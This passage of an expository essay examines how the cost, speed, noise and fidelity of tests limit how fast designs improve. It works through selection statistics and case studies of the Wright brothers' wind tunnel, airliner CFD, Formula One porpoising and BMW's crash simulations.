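# Cheap testing and the speed of design improvement

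## How the cost of a test limits the pace of design

People who design things such as aeroplanes, medicines, web pages or computer programs rarely get them right by thought alone. They try out a version, keep it if it does better than the one they had, and then propose another. Each version, or each idea for changing the design, is a candidate, and a test is any procedure that gives a candidate a score. A designer who can afford only a few tests a year can make only a few informed choices a year, so the price, speed and accuracy of testing limit how fast a design can improve. Economists have used versions of this claim to explain why some fields advance much faster than others. It also applies to AI research, where a programmer can try some ideas in minutes and others only by training a large model at great expense.

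### The design loop

In 1969 Herbert Simon described design as generating alternatives and then testing them against requirements, usually in a series of nested cycles. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 1999) describes how later writers divided the cycle further. One pair added a step for building the prototype, and Thomke added another for analysing the result to work out why the prototype failed. This work can take up much of a project. The paper cites a 1977 study of research and development teams that spent 77.3% of their time on experimentation and analysis, and a 1996 study in which testers made up 45% of Microsoft's development staff. Both figures are old and come from particular organisations, so they don't show how common this is.

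The cost of testing a product depends partly on whether its parts affect one another. A lock is part of a door, which is part of a car, and each has its own cycle of design and testing. If a product has three parts with ten options each, and the parts do not affect one another, as in a modular design, a designer can settle each part separately in a total of 30 tests. If the parts interact, as in an integral design, there are 1,000 combinations to consider. Loch and colleagues conclude that a modular product can be much cheaper to test than an integral one.

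Natural selection follows the same loop without a designer. Mutation produces the candidates, and survival and breeding determine their scores. One test therefore lasts an organism's lifetime, and a bad score often means death. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that all knowledge grows in this way, by blind variation and selective retention, but that animals and people have acquired substitutes for the deadly test. He called these substitutes "vicarious selectors", which the Principia Cybernetica Web, a reference site on cybernetics, describes as knowledge kept from earlier selection that screens a trial internally before the environment does. For example, an animal that can see a cliff edge doesn't have to discover it by falling. An engineer's scale model or simulation does the same job, and a cheaper test like this is usually called a surrogate. *The Organization of Knowledge*, a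 philosophical critique of Campbell, objects that he didn't explain what makes one thing a valid stand-in for another. This matters to engineers because a surrogate is useful only if it ranks candidates roughly as the real world would.

### Cost, delay, noise and fidelity

Four properties are enough to describe most tests: cost, delay, noise and fidelity. Cost covers materials, equipment and labour, and varies widely. Loch and colleagues reported that at the end of the 1990s, a physical prototype for a car crash test could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a drug firm with automated equipment could make and test a chemical compound for a few dollars. Delay is the time between starting a test and getting its result. Noise is random variation that makes the same candidate score differently when tested again. Fidelity is how closely scores track real performance, measured as their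 correlation across candidates, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means a useless one.

Noise and low fidelity are easy to confuse because both make a score misleading, but repeating a test reduces only the error from noise. A computer simulation of a crash may return the same number every time and still be wrong about the real car, so running it again will not help. A road trial of the real car may be right on average but vary with the driver and the weather, so the designer can average many runs. Noise also lowers the correlation between a single score and the truth, so one run of a noisy test has lower fidelity than the average of many runs. Loch and colleagues combine the two. In their model, a yes-or-no test of fidelity f gives the right answer with probability (1 + f)/2, which is 75% when f = 0.5.

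The simplest version of their model also shows a trade-off between the cost of testing and delay. A designer has N candidates, exactly one of which is right, and testing a candidate reveals for certain whether it is the right one. Each test costs c, and each round of waiting for results costs w. Testing everything at once saves time but pays for many tests that an earlier result would have made unnecessary. The cheapest plan splits the candidates into batches, and the number of batches is the whole part of ½ + √(¼ + 2cN/w), less one. With 100 candidates and a test that costs as much as one round of waiting, the best plan has 13 batches and finds the answer after five rounds on average. The designer should test all 100 candidates together if the cost of a test falls to a hundredth of that, and one at a time if the cost of waiting does instead.

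So cheaper tests favour large batches, while faster tests favour learning from each test before running the next. Drug firms moved to large batches when the price of screening collapsed, going from perhaps five or ten compounds in a round to hundreds or thousands. The model probably understates the value of speed, because in it a failed test only rules out one candidate, whereas an engineer who watches a prototype break usually learns something about the next one.

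### Picking the best of many candidates

How much does a designer gain by testing more? Suppose the candidates' true quality follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and measure quality in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. About two thirds of candidates lie within one standard deviation of the average. The designer tests n of them once each, with a test of fidelity r, and keeps the top scorer. If the scores are normal too, the expected gain over an average candidate is

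gain = r × m(n)

where m(n) is the average size of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal curve. The factor r is there because a high score is partly deserved and partly error. A candidate that scores z standard deviations above the average is, on average, only r × z above it in truth.

No simple exact formula exists for m(n), but computers can calculate it easily. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives 5.015 as the average distance between the lowest and highest of 100 draws, and m(100) is half of that, about 2.51. For 10,000 draws, a simulation in Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives about 3.85.

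| Candidates tested | m(n) | Gain at r = 0.5 | Gain at r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.93 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 2.96 |
| 10 billion | 6.45 | 3.22 | 4.96 |

With a test of fidelity 0.5, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the gain from about 1.25 to 1.93 standard deviations, so the designer pays for a hundred times as many tests to get about one and a half times the improvement. Raising the fidelity to about 0.77 achieves the same gain with the original 100 tests. Even a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 helps about as much as testing nearly five times as many candidates. This is the main reason a cheap test can be a bad bargain, and *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) models drug screening on the same idea. Firms can avoid part of this trade-off by using cheap and expensive tests together, a strategy close to the one that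 *Optimal Prototyping with Noisy Measurements* analyzes mathematically.

The candidate that scores highest on a test will usually not be the best one. In Gwern's simulations, a test of 100 candidates needs a fidelity of about 0.91 to have even a 50% chance of picking the best, and the required fidelity rises slowly with the number of candidates. But a designer seldom needs the very best candidate, and the average quality of the winner keeps rising as more candidates are tested, even though the chance of finding the best one shrinks.

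The formula rests on two assumptions that real design often breaks. One is that quality follows a normal curve, which has thin tails, so extreme candidates are very rare and not very extreme. If quality instead follows a log-normal curve, where most candidates are mediocre and a few are enormously better, testing more candidates helps far more. In Gwern's simulation, the best of 10,000 log-normal draws was about 50, or some 22 standard deviations above the average, compared with 3.85 for the normal curve. Much of the disagreement about the value of mass testing is about which curve better fits ideas in a given field, which is an empirical question.

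The other assumption is that the designer selects only once. Suppose the same 10,000 tests were split into 100 successive rounds of 100, each starting from the winner of the last. At fidelity 0.5, every round would add 1.25 standard deviations, for a total of about 125, compared with 1.93 from a single round of 10,000. This total assumes that each new batch of candidates varies as widely around the latest winner as the first batch did around the starting point, which cannot go on for long in practice because good changes get harder to find. But the difference is so large that many rounds would still be better even if the total gain were much smaller than 125. The time a test takes can matter as much as its price, because a hundred rounds take a few days with one-hour tests and a century with one-year tests.

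### Detecting a small improvement

Choosing among many candidates is only half of a designer's problem. The other half is to find out whether one particular change is an improvement at all when the scores are noisy. Here statisticians have a rule of thumb, which Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, recommended to his colleagues in the drug industry as worth memorising:

trials per arm ≈ 16 × (noise / effect)²

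An arm is one of the two groups being compared, the old design or the new one, and a trial is one observation in it, such as a run, a patient or a visitor. Noise is the standard deviation of the scores within an arm, and the effect is the true difference between the two arms' averages. The 16 applies to the customary standards of proof, a 5% significance level and 80% power. At that significance level, a change that does nothing will pass as a real difference one time in twenty. At that power, the test will detect a real effect of the stated size four times in five.

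*Power Tools for Epidemiologists* sets out the short calculation behind the 16. With n trials in each arm, the measured difference between the averages has a standard error of noise × √(2/n). To count as significant at 5%, that difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen four times in five, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8², or about 15.7, times the squared ratio of noise to effect. Stricter standards raise the multiplier. Lehr's table gives 30 for 90% power at the 1% level. The approximation slightly overstates the power of very small samples. With ten trials per arm, the real power is 76% rather than 80%.

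Under Lehr's rule, the number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference to be detected, so halving the difference quadruples the number of patients. In one of Lehr's examples, a drug works for 45% of patients and a placebo works for 35%, so each group needs 384 patients. If the difference were five percentage points instead of ten, around the same average, each group would need 1,536.

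Early in a design's development, there are large faults to fix, and a good change might improve performance by 10%. If scores vary by 10% from run to run, 16 trials per arm will confirm it. Later, when the large faults are gone, a good change improves performance by only 1%, and confirming it takes 1,600 trials per arm. At 0.1%, it takes 160,000. Even if each trial is as precise as before and costs the same, finding out whether one change works then costs 10,000 times as much as it did at the start. If the typical improvement halves every year, the price of a trial has to fall by a factor of four every year to keep the cost of testing one change constant.

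The other formula also gives smaller gains as a design matures. Late candidates differ less from one another, so there is less to gain by selecting the best, and a test error of fixed size hides a larger share of the remaining differences. If a test has a fidelity of 0.5 and the spread of the candidates halves while the size of the test's error stays the same, the fidelity drops to about 0.28, and the gain from the best of 100 falls to less than a third of what it was. Surrogates may also become less relevant, because the small effects that remain can depend on details that a scale model or a simplified simulation omits.

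Designers can sometimes manage with fewer trials. Halving the noise cuts the number needed to a quarter, and laboratory conditions often do this by holding fixed what would vary outside. Designers can also settle for less than statistical proof. With the 1% improvement, a designer who ran 100 trials of each version instead of 1,600, and kept whichever averaged higher, would choose the better one about three times in four. That is a sensible policy when a change is easy to reverse, but a poor one for a new drug or an airliner's wing, where adopting a harmful change could kill people, so such fields need something closer to the full number of trials.

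### A strong claim and a weak one

The claim that the cost of testing limits the pace of design has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that a design improves faster when its tests become cheaper, other things being equal. The strong form is that no design improves fast unless its designers can test cheaply. Here "cheap" means cheap enough relative to the designers' budget that they can afford many tests. Neither form implies that cheap tests are sufficient, since repeating a test with zero fidelity does not improve the design.

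The weak form is hard to deny, since m(n) rises with n. The open question is how large the effect is, and on the normal curve the gain from a larger n alone is rather small. The strong form is more interesting because a single clear counterexample would refute it.

Spescha (2026) argues in *Why Some Sciences Achieve More Rapid Progress* that the nature of a field's testing determines its progress, and that the fastest-moving fields have tests that are accurate, quick, inexpensive and easy to run in parallel. Laboratory sciences and engineering have such tests, while sciences that study economies or societies mostly do not. The pattern is real enough, but a comparison between whole sciences is weak evidence by itself, because chemistry and economics differ in many ways besides the price of an experiment.

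The economist Richard Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, asked why computing and parts of medicine had advanced so far when teaching and business management had hardly moved in a century. The fast fields all seemed to him to have a strong applied science. He pointed out that such a science both suggests which changes are likely to work and supplies quick, cheap ways of trying them, such as pilot plants for chemical processes and computer models. Better theory and cheaper testing therefore tend to arrive together, so progress credited to one may be due to the other. Nelson's lecture slides, *The Uneven Evolution of Human Know-how*, list further explanations: some fields receive more money or better people, and some problems are harder.

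The best-of-n formula helps distinguish these rival explanations. In real units, the gain from one round is the spread of the candidates times r times m(n). An easier problem is one where candidates differ widely and many of them are good. More money buys a larger n, as a lower price per test does, so money is a rival explanation only when the price of a test has not changed. Theory can raise the quality of the average candidate before any testing, and it can improve the fidelity of surrogates. Only raising the average quality is an alternative to testing.

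The strongest evidence would come from a field where the price or speed of a test changed suddenly while budgets, theory and the problem itself stayed much the same. If improvement speeds up soon after a test becomes cheaper or faster, that supports the weak form, and the size of the jump indicates how much testing mattered. Comparing two teams that work on the same problem at the same time, with tests of very different prices, is almost as close to an experiment, though the team with the cheaper test may also be more able, and may have the cheap test for that reason. Fields with poor theory and good testing are also informative, because if they advance quickly, theory cannot be the whole explanation. Nelson argued that practical know-how can keep advancing on a weak science if practitioners can vary what they do, evaluate the results in actual use and copy what works.

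A design that improved fast while every useful test of it stayed slow and expensive would be evidence against the strong form of the claim. Its designers would presumably have understood it so well that most of the few candidates they tried were good. In all of these cases, it matters whether the improvement or the cheap tests came first. Success attracts money, which pays for wind tunnels and computers, so a field may have cheap tests because it was already improving. If the improvement began before the tests became cheap, cheap testing cannot have started it.

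## The Wright brothers' wind tunnel

Around 1900 several inventors were trying to build a powered aircraft that could carry a person. Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle business in Dayton, Ohio, flew gliders and then tested small model wings in a wind tunnel, a box with a fan. Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, built one large machine with government money and launched it from a houseboat. The Wrights flew first, on 17 December 1903, nine days after Langley's machine crashed for the second time. Both teams worked on the same problem in the same years, so the case is a fairly good comparison of cheap tests with expensive ones, although the brothers also had a better idea of how to steer.

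### Gliders that lifted too little

Designers of the time calculated a wing's lift in pounds as

lift = k × area × speed² × C

Here k is the force a one-mile-an-hour wind exerts on a square foot of flat plate facing it, and C is the ratio of the wing's lift to the force on a flat plate of the same area facing the same wind. C depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. The Wrights took k = 0.005 from John Smeaton, an eighteenth-century engineer, and C from a table by Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pilot of the 1890s.

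The Wrights' 1901 glider had 308 square feet of wing. Lilienthal's table gave a C of 0.545 for an angle of three degrees, so the formula predicts that a 17-mile-an-hour wind will lift 243 pounds at that angle. The glider and pilot together weighed 240 pounds. But the Wrights report in *The Early History of the Airplane* that such a wind would not hold up even the empty glider, which weighed 100 pounds. Their 1900 glider had also lifted too little.

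Wilbur came to suspect that the brothers' wind gauge read nearly 15% too high, that Smeaton's k was at least 20% too large and that Lilienthal's C was nearly 50% too large. Correcting all three brings the prediction down to about 100 pounds, and the double-decked wings probably lost a little more lift by interfering with each other. These moderate errors had multiplied into a very large one, and a full-size glider could reveal only their combined effect.

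Full-size trials were also slow. In 1900 the brothers made about a dozen glides, totaling about two minutes in the air. For 1901, Wilbur wrote to Octave Chanute, an engineer who advised many early experimenters, that he planned a trip of six to eight weeks to the North Carolina coast, with a shed to house the glider. He expected to spend about all that the brothers felt they should (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, 1901). At one glider a year, the search for a workable design could have taken several lifetimes, according to *The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel*.

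### From a bicycle to a tunnel

The first cheap test used a bicycle. The brothers laid a spare wheel flat on a spar in front of the handlebars, and fixed to its rim a small curved wing and a flat plate two thirds as large. The wind against the plate pushed the wheel one way, while the wing's lift pushed it the other. According to Lilienthal's table, the two should have balanced with the wing at 5° to the wind, but Wilbur reported in a letter of 6 October 1901 that they balanced at 18°. The brothers could not use the bicycle to take measurements at the small angles at which gliders fly, because the forces were tiny compared with the weight of the apparatus. The conditions were also hard to control, according to NASA.

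So the brothers moved indoors. They put a fan at one end of a trough and a small vane in the stream of air. This worked well enough that they built proper instruments, called balances. Engler, who built a replica of the lift balance, describes its operation in *The Story of the Wright Brothers Wind Tunnel*. It had two pairs of arms, one above the other, on the same vertical axles. The upper arms carried a model wing standing on edge, so its lift pushed sideways. The lower arms carried flat plates of the same total area, which faced the wind. The lift swung the arms to one side, and the pressure on the plates pushed them back. The experimenter then turned the upper arms, which only friction held in place, until they lined up with the wind again. In that position the wing's drag pulled straight back and no longer affected the reading.

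If each arm has length a and the lower pair comes to rest at an angle θ to the wind, the lift turns the axle with a torque of lift × a, and the plates resist with a torque of pressure × a × sin θ. The two are equal when

sin θ = lift / pressure = C

A reading of 30° therefore meant that C was 0.5. Both the lift and the pressure are proportional to k, the area and the square of the speed, so all three cancel. The brothers did not need to know Smeaton's number or even the speed of the wind.

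A second balance measured the ratio of drag to lift. The experimenter turned the whole balance to set the wing's angle, then read a second angle from the pointer. The tangent of their sum gave the ratio, which determines how steeply a glider descends. If drag is a tenth of lift, the path slopes down at just under 6°.

The first version of the lift balance was off by perhaps 10%, according to Wilbur's letter of 16 October 1901. Outdoors, a person standing several feet downwind could spoil a reading, but repeated readings at the same angle agreed inside a long box with a glass lid. The brothers doubted their instrument when an early result showed that a square plate met more pressure at 30° than at 45°. To check the result, they built a weather vane from two plates that would be unable to point steadily into the wind if the result was right, and the vane behaved as their figures predicted.

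### Fifty wings in two months

The brothers hammered, filed and soldered their models from strips of thin steel. Most had an area of only six square inches. NASA's *Wright Wind Tunnel Models* says they made between one and two hundred and tested about 30 in detail. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission says they tested about 200 shapes in trial runs and 38 in the formal series that began on 22 November. The brothers wrote that they measured nearly 50 wings, each from 0° to 45° in steps of 2½°. That is 19 angles per wing, or roughly 900 readings of lift alone. They finished by the end of December, about two months after the lift balance was ready.

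In their own account, the Wright brothers gave no price for the tunnel and wrote only that their spending "was not great". The tunnel was a wooden box, and Engler says they made its balances from old hacksaw blades and bicycle spokes. Biographers usually put the cost of all the brothers' work up to the first powered flight at about $1,000.

| Test | Trials | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Lilienthal's glides | about 1,800, of ten seconds each | five years |
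| The Wrights' first two gliders | about 50 glides | 1900 and 1901 |
| The Wrights' tunnel | about 900 lift readings on nearly 50 wings | two months |
| The Wrights' third glider | nearly 1,000 glides | September and October 1902 |
| Langley's full-size machine | 2 launches | 1898 to 1903 |

The figure for Lilienthal follows from Wilbur's estimate that Lilienthal had spent five hours in the air, ten seconds at a time. Lilienthal had also measured wings indoors, on a whirling arm, so he could test lift easily. But he had no easy way to practise balancing, and he died in a glider in 1896.

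Langley had perhaps fifty times as much money as the Wrights, so money cannot be the reason they won. The War Department gave him $50,000, and Financial History (2017) describes a staff of seven machinists and three carpenters under a chief engineer. His two launches therefore cost about $25,000 each, including the machine and its engine. Langley could not work out what had gone wrong in the first crash, and a team that can afford only two trials learns very little from a failure it can't explain. Pilotfriend's *Samuel P. Langley and the Aerodrome* relates that he launched again on 8 December because winter was coming and the War Department was impatient, and the result was the same.

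### From the tables to the aeroplane

Much of the tunnel's value came from changing one feature at a time, such as the depth of a wing's curve or the ratio of its length to its width, so that the brothers learned what each feature did. NASA notes that they never tested a model of the wing they used in 1902. Wilbur said that wing was based on the average performance of three models, whereas the best-of-n formula assumes a designer simply picks the top scorer.

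The Wrights' own tables also changed their view of Lilienthal's work. On 6 October Wilbur was "absolutely certain" that Lilienthal's table was seriously wrong, but ten days later he thought it was much closer to the truth than he had believed. According to NASA, Lilienthal had measured his own wing well enough, but the Wrights had applied his numbers to wings of a different shape. Smeaton's k was wrong, however, and Wilbur settled on 0.0033, close to the values Langley and the Weather Bureau had found.

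The Wrights' 1902 glider had longer, narrower wings, and Engler calls it the first of their machines to produce the lift they had predicted. It also let them check the tunnel's figures against real flights.

The brothers also needed propellers for their 1903 aeroplane. They regarded a propeller as a wing that travels in a spiral, so their tables of lift and drag applied to it. Marine engineers could offer only rules of thumb, and the brothers could not afford a long series of propeller trials, so they argued about the theory for months until they could design a propeller by calculation. Their first propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, which they reckoned was about a third better than Langley or the inventor Hiram Maxim had achieved. Calculation replaced most of the propeller tests, but it relied on measurements from the wind tunnel.

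The Wrights used another very cheap test when Chanute warned that the driving chains might waste 20% of the power, more than the brothers could spare. They hung a chain over a sprocket with bags of sand on each side and measured how much extra weight it took to move it. The loss was about 5%. Workshop tests were less reliable for the propeller shafts. A trial in Dayton showed that the first set was too weak, and a heavier set passed. But when the engine ran on the machine itself at Kitty Hawk, one of the heavier shafts developed a flaw, and after repairs one cracked, which delayed the first flight by weeks.

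### What a small model can and cannot show

The lift coefficient C, the ratio of drag to lift, and the angle at which lift begins are all pure ratios or angles, so they carry over at least approximately from a model to a full-size wing of the same shape. Forces in pounds do not, but the formula for lift converts them. Weight grows faster than strength as a machine gets larger. Doubling every dimension makes the machine eight times as heavy but gives each spar only four times the cross-section. The brothers had met a version of this problem as boys, when their copies of a toy helicopter flew worse the larger they made them. Langley had flown large powered models, as Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts, but those flights did not show that the full-size frame would hold. Orville Wright, who was by then in a bitter dispute with the Smithsonian, later wrote that the full-size machine's wing spars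 had collapsed.

Even C varies slightly with size, because air is slightly viscous. Engineers measure this effect with the Reynolds number, which is speed × length × density / viscosity. When two wings have the same shape and the same Reynolds number, air flows around them in the same pattern, as long as speeds stay well below that of sound. At 20 miles an hour, the number is about 15,000 for a model wing one inch from front to back and about 900,000 for a glider's wing of five feet, so the Wrights were testing at about a sixtieth of the right value. This did little harm, partly because the effect is smaller for thin curved plates, like their models, than for thick wings. In small, slow tunnels, it made thick wings look worse than they were, and repeating the measurements would not have corrected the error. This probably helped to keep designers on thin wings until late in the First World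 War.

Later engineers spent heavily to remove the scale error in tests of small models. *The Wind and Beyond* (Hansen, Taylor and colleagues, 2003) lists, among other documents, a 1920 proposal to compare wings in models and in free flight, a 1925 report on a tunnel filled with compressed air and a 1933 report on a full-scale tunnel. Compressing the air to twenty times its normal density raises the Reynolds number twentyfold without a bigger model.

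In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), the historian of engineering Walter Vincenti described how others made the Wrights' method systematic. He examined the propeller tests that William Durand and Everett Lesley ran at Stanford University from 1916 to 1926, starting with 48 model propellers, each three feet across. They varied features such as the pitch and width of the blades in regular steps. Vincenti called this parameter variation and traced it back to Smeaton's experiments on water wheels and windmills. He argued that it gives designers usable numbers where no adequate theory exists. It suits propellers well because, as the Wrights had also found, no single propeller is best for every aeroplane, so a designer needs a chart of how different propellers perform more than a single best design. When Durand and Lesley compared their models with full-size propellers in flight,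 the full-size propellers' thrust and power were 6 to 10% higher, but the efficiencies were close. An error that shifts every candidate by about the same percentage hardly affects their ranking.

### The case for control

The main rival explanation is that the Wrights succeeded because they understood control. Wilbur himself wrote in 1901 that wings and engines were already mostly good enough, but that balancing and steering remained unsolved. Maxim's machine of 1893 had lifted 8,000 pounds but failed because nobody could balance it. Invention & Technology's *The Feud Between The Wright Brothers & The Smithsonian* describes Langley's pilot as little more than a helpless passenger. The Wrights' solution, twisting the wings to keep the machine level, already worked in their 1900 glider, before they had a tunnel.

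The Wright brothers developed their control system mostly in full-size flight, and a cheaper test misled them. When they flew a glider as a kite, with cords to the ground, twisting the wings turned it one way. In free flight it turned the other way, because the wing at the steeper angle met more drag and slowed down. They fixed this during the glides of October 1902 by adding a movable rudder linked to the wings, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Wilbur and Orville Wright*. In a letter of December 1904, Wilbur counted 105 starts that year and reported curing a fault in short turns, but the brothers didn't solve the last of their trouble with turning until September 1905.

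The Wrights needed wings with enough lift before they could practice control in the air. Poor lift limited their practice in 1900 to two minutes, while the 1902 wings, designed with data from the tunnel, allowed nearly a thousand glides in two months. The tunnel therefore also made control easier to test, so its contribution is hard to separate from that of practice. The brothers later said that their laboratory work "alone made an early solution of the flying problem possible", although their patent on the control system gave them some reason to credit control instead.

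Truth in Aviation History, a blog hostile to the Wrights, objects that the tunnel merely led them back to wing shapes that Lilienthal and others had already used. This is partly true, and reading Lilienthal more carefully might have saved them a season. But it would not have corrected Smeaton's coefficient or given them the range of measurements they used for the propellers.

Francis Wenham had already built a wind tunnel in England in 1871, and Engler notes that several other experimenters used tunnels over the next thirty years without producing an aeroplane. In his view, these earlier workers often measured the wrong forces or misread their results, and none checked their figures against an aircraft in flight.

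## Computer simulation in the design of airliners and cars

A wind-tunnel model of a modern airliner costs far more than the Wrights' strips of steel, and a crash test destroys a prototype car. Since the 1970s, engineers in both industries have increasingly used computers to calculate how candidate designs would behave, and built only the promising ones. Such a calculation is a surrogate with little or no noise, so its value depends on its cost, delay and fidelity.

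### How a computer calculates airflow

Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) calculates how air or another fluid moves around a shape. It uses the Navier–Stokes equations, which nineteenth-century physicists derived from the principles that air does not appear or vanish and that its momentum changes only when a force such as pressure or friction acts on it. Nobody can solve these equations exactly for an airliner, so an engineer divides the space around the shape into millions of small cells and gives each a starting speed and pressure. The computer works out how much air and momentum each cell passes to its neighbours, corrects the values, and repeats this until they settle. Adding up the pressure and friction over the shape's surface then gives the lift and drag.

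The main approximation concerns turbulence. Air near a wing swirls in eddies, the smallest of them a fraction of a millimetre across. The computation needed to simulate every eddy grows roughly with the cube of the Reynolds number. For an airliner's wing in cruise that number is around 40 million, about 2,700 times its value for the Wrights' models, so the computation would be some 20 billion times as great. Engineers usually calculate only the average flow and estimate the effect of the eddies with a turbulence model, a set of formulas fitted to experiments. Using smaller cells reduces the error from dividing up the space, but does not correct errors in the turbulence model.

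### Fewer wings in the tunnel

Boeing built and tested about 77 wings for the 767 around 1980 but only seven for later models such as the 787 and 747-8, according to Doug Ball, its chief engineer for enabling technology, in the Council on Competitiveness' *Boeing Catches a Lift with High Performance Computing* (2009). Ball's *Contributions of CFD to the 787* (2008) also charts 77 wings for the 767, 11 to 38 for the company's other airliners, and a sixtyfold rise in CFD runs. Boeing's press releases give different figures, with "more than 50" wings for the 767 (Boeing, 2003) and up to 60 for past aircraft (Boeing, 2004). In both, the company expected about a dozen or fewer for the 787. Boeing evidently counted in more than one way, but the number fell by at least three quarters on any of these counts.

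According to Ball, the 777's wing is 21% thicker than those of the 757 and 767, yet faster. This was an advance because a thicker wing can be lighter for the same strength and hold more fuel, but normally has more drag near the speed of sound.

Total tunnel testing fell by only about half, however, which suggests that each remaining wing received more of it. Ball (2003) attributed this to the different costs of the two tests in *The Impact of Computational Fluid Dynamics On Commercial Aircraft Development*. In a tunnel the first measurement is expensive, because someone has to build the model, but further measurements at other speeds and angles are cheap. In CFD each calculation costs about as much as the first. An airliner needs more than 30,000 results. In 2003 a demanding calculation took ten hours on about 60 processors, so running 30,000 one after another would have taken 34 years. Ball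 wanted 50 solutions a second, which would have cut that to ten minutes.

CFD was therefore cheaper for comparing many shapes under a few conditions, while the tunnel was cheaper for measuring one shape under thousands of conditions. Engine housings suited CFD well. Each housing tested in the tunnel cost $150,000, and by 2003 Boeing had designed two engine installations using CFD alone. But Boeing (2014) still used tunnels when developing the 777X, to check its CFD predictions and its estimates of cruise performance, and to collect early data on structural loads.

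### Air that leaves the surface

In cruise, air follows the wing closely, and turbulence models work well because engineers fitted them largely to flows of this kind. If the wing tilts too far, the air near its upper surface slows down and breaks away. Large, unsteady eddies form behind that point, and the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. The point where the air breaks away depends on the thin layer of air next to the surface, whose turbulence the model only estimates. A small error in that estimate can move the point and greatly change the predicted lift.

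Airliners come closest to this condition at take-off and landing, with flaps extended. *Boeing Perspective on the CFD Grand Challenges* (Wells, 2020) describes predicting such flows as a challenge for 15 years or more. Separation also surprised engineers in early flight tests of the F/A-18E/F fighter, which could roll without a command from the pilot because air separated unevenly from its wings near the speed of sound. Engineers then tested whether CFD could predict the sudden loss of lift that wind tunnel tests had shown (Anderson, 2012).

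Formula One teams had a similar surprise in 2022, when new rules led them to use the car's floor to generate most of their downforce, the aerodynamic force that presses a car onto the track. Suction increases as the floor gets lower, until the air underneath stalls. The car then loses its downforce and rises, the airflow recovers, and the floor pulls the car down again. This cycle made cars bounce along the straights at the first pre-season test, although Formula One cars had had the same problem 40 years earlier. Speedcafe's *Teams underestimated F1 2022 aero rules* quotes Ferrari's team principal, Mattia Binotto, as saying that most teams had at least underestimated the problem.

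The teams' main surrogates, the wind tunnel and CFD, were both poor at reproducing this bouncing. The Race's *Why a four-decade-old problem took F1 teams by surprise* explains that a tunnel model set very low would damage the moving belt that stands in for the road, and that the models move too slowly to reproduce the bounce. The rules also limited the tunnel's speed to 180 km/h, while the bouncing began at 250 to 270 km/h, according to a remark by Binotto that a reader posted on MotoIQ. CFD is less accurate close to the ground and usually treats the car as fixed in place. MotoIQ notes that simulating a bouncing car would take far more computing than teams normally use under the sport's limits.

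Choosing designs by their simulated downforce made the error worse. In *A major F1 headache isn't going anywhere in 2023*, Straw warns of designers "taken in by appealing downforce figures" from simulation. A calculation that holds the car at a fixed height systematically overrates the floors that work best very close to the road, so testing more candidates would probably have made the designers' problems worse.

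Theory helped Ferrari foresee the bouncing, known as porpoising, during design, although its simulator never showed it, according to RacingNews365's *How Ferrari planned for porpoising before pre-season testing*. Mercedes, which struggled with the bouncing for half the season, later upgraded its CFD to reproduce it, as Foster reports in *Mercedes made factory tweaks after W13's early-season porpoising struggles*.

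### Ninety thousand crashes

To simulate a crash, engineers divide the car's structure into small pieces, called finite elements, and give each one rules for how its material bends, stretches and tears. The program advances in steps of about a millionth of a second, so a crash lasting a tenth of a second takes about 100,000 steps. *The impact of crash simulation on productivity and problem-solving in automotive R&D*, by Spethmann, Thomke and Herstatt, traces the distinct stages of German carmakers' use of the method over 35 years.

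BMW ran about 90,000 crash simulations for its latest 7 Series, according to BMW Group's *Hybrid homologation of the future* (2026). Each simulation can take around 30 hours on roughly 300 processors. Building 90,000 physical prototypes would cost $18 billion at $200,000 each, a price within the range that Loch and colleagues gave for the late 1990s. Without simulation, BMW would realistically have run far fewer tests.

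Physical tests also come late, because engineers can run them only when the design is mature enough for building prototypes, as WardsAuto notes in *BMW using AI to plan crash test performance on drawing board*. By then, changes are expensive. Simulated crashes can start much earlier. Each takes 30 hours, so engineers could run nearly 300 successive rounds a year if they analyzed the results immediately, and each round can include many candidate designs in parallel. Analysis may therefore become the slower step, and in July 2026 BMW Group (2026) announced work with the French company Mistral AI to speed it up.

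The number of simulations does not measure how much safer a car became, because some of the extra testing is done to meet growing demands. *VW to eliminate prototypes from crash testing*, a blog post by ESI Group, which sells simulation software, says that simulation spared Volkswagen from building some prototypes, but that the number and complexity of crash cases also grew.

BMW spent about twenty years checking its simulation methods against physical crashes. Its head of virtual safety testing, Frank Bauer, says that simulation has gone from a rough tool for comparisons to a reliable source of absolute figures. Regulators need absolute figures because they have to know whether a particular car meets a fixed limit, while a designer only needs to rank the options correctly.

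### Neural networks in place of the solver

More recently, engineers have trained neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, on finished simulations so that they can predict the result for a new shape without running another simulation. *CarBench* (Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven such networks on some 8,000 simulated cars. One of the better ones, Transolver, predicted the pressure at 10,000 points on a car in about 30 milliseconds, and over the whole surface in one to two seconds. A conventional simulation can take hours. Two seconds is 1,800 times faster than even a one-hour simulation, not counting the time spent running the simulations used for training.

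The network's error depends heavily on whether its training data included similar cars. Elrefaie and colleagues divided the size of the error by the size of the pressure, so that a prediction of zero everywhere would score 100%. Transolver's error was 15% on new cars of familiar body types. When the researchers left one body type out of the training data and tested on it, the error was 17% for notchbacks, 24% for estates and 49% for fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail. The training set without fastbacks was also much smaller than the others, so the unfamiliar shape may not be the only cause of the 49% error.

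Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*. They applied five neural networks, trained on 436 simulations of one type of car, to four other collections of simulations that also differed in solver and flow conditions.

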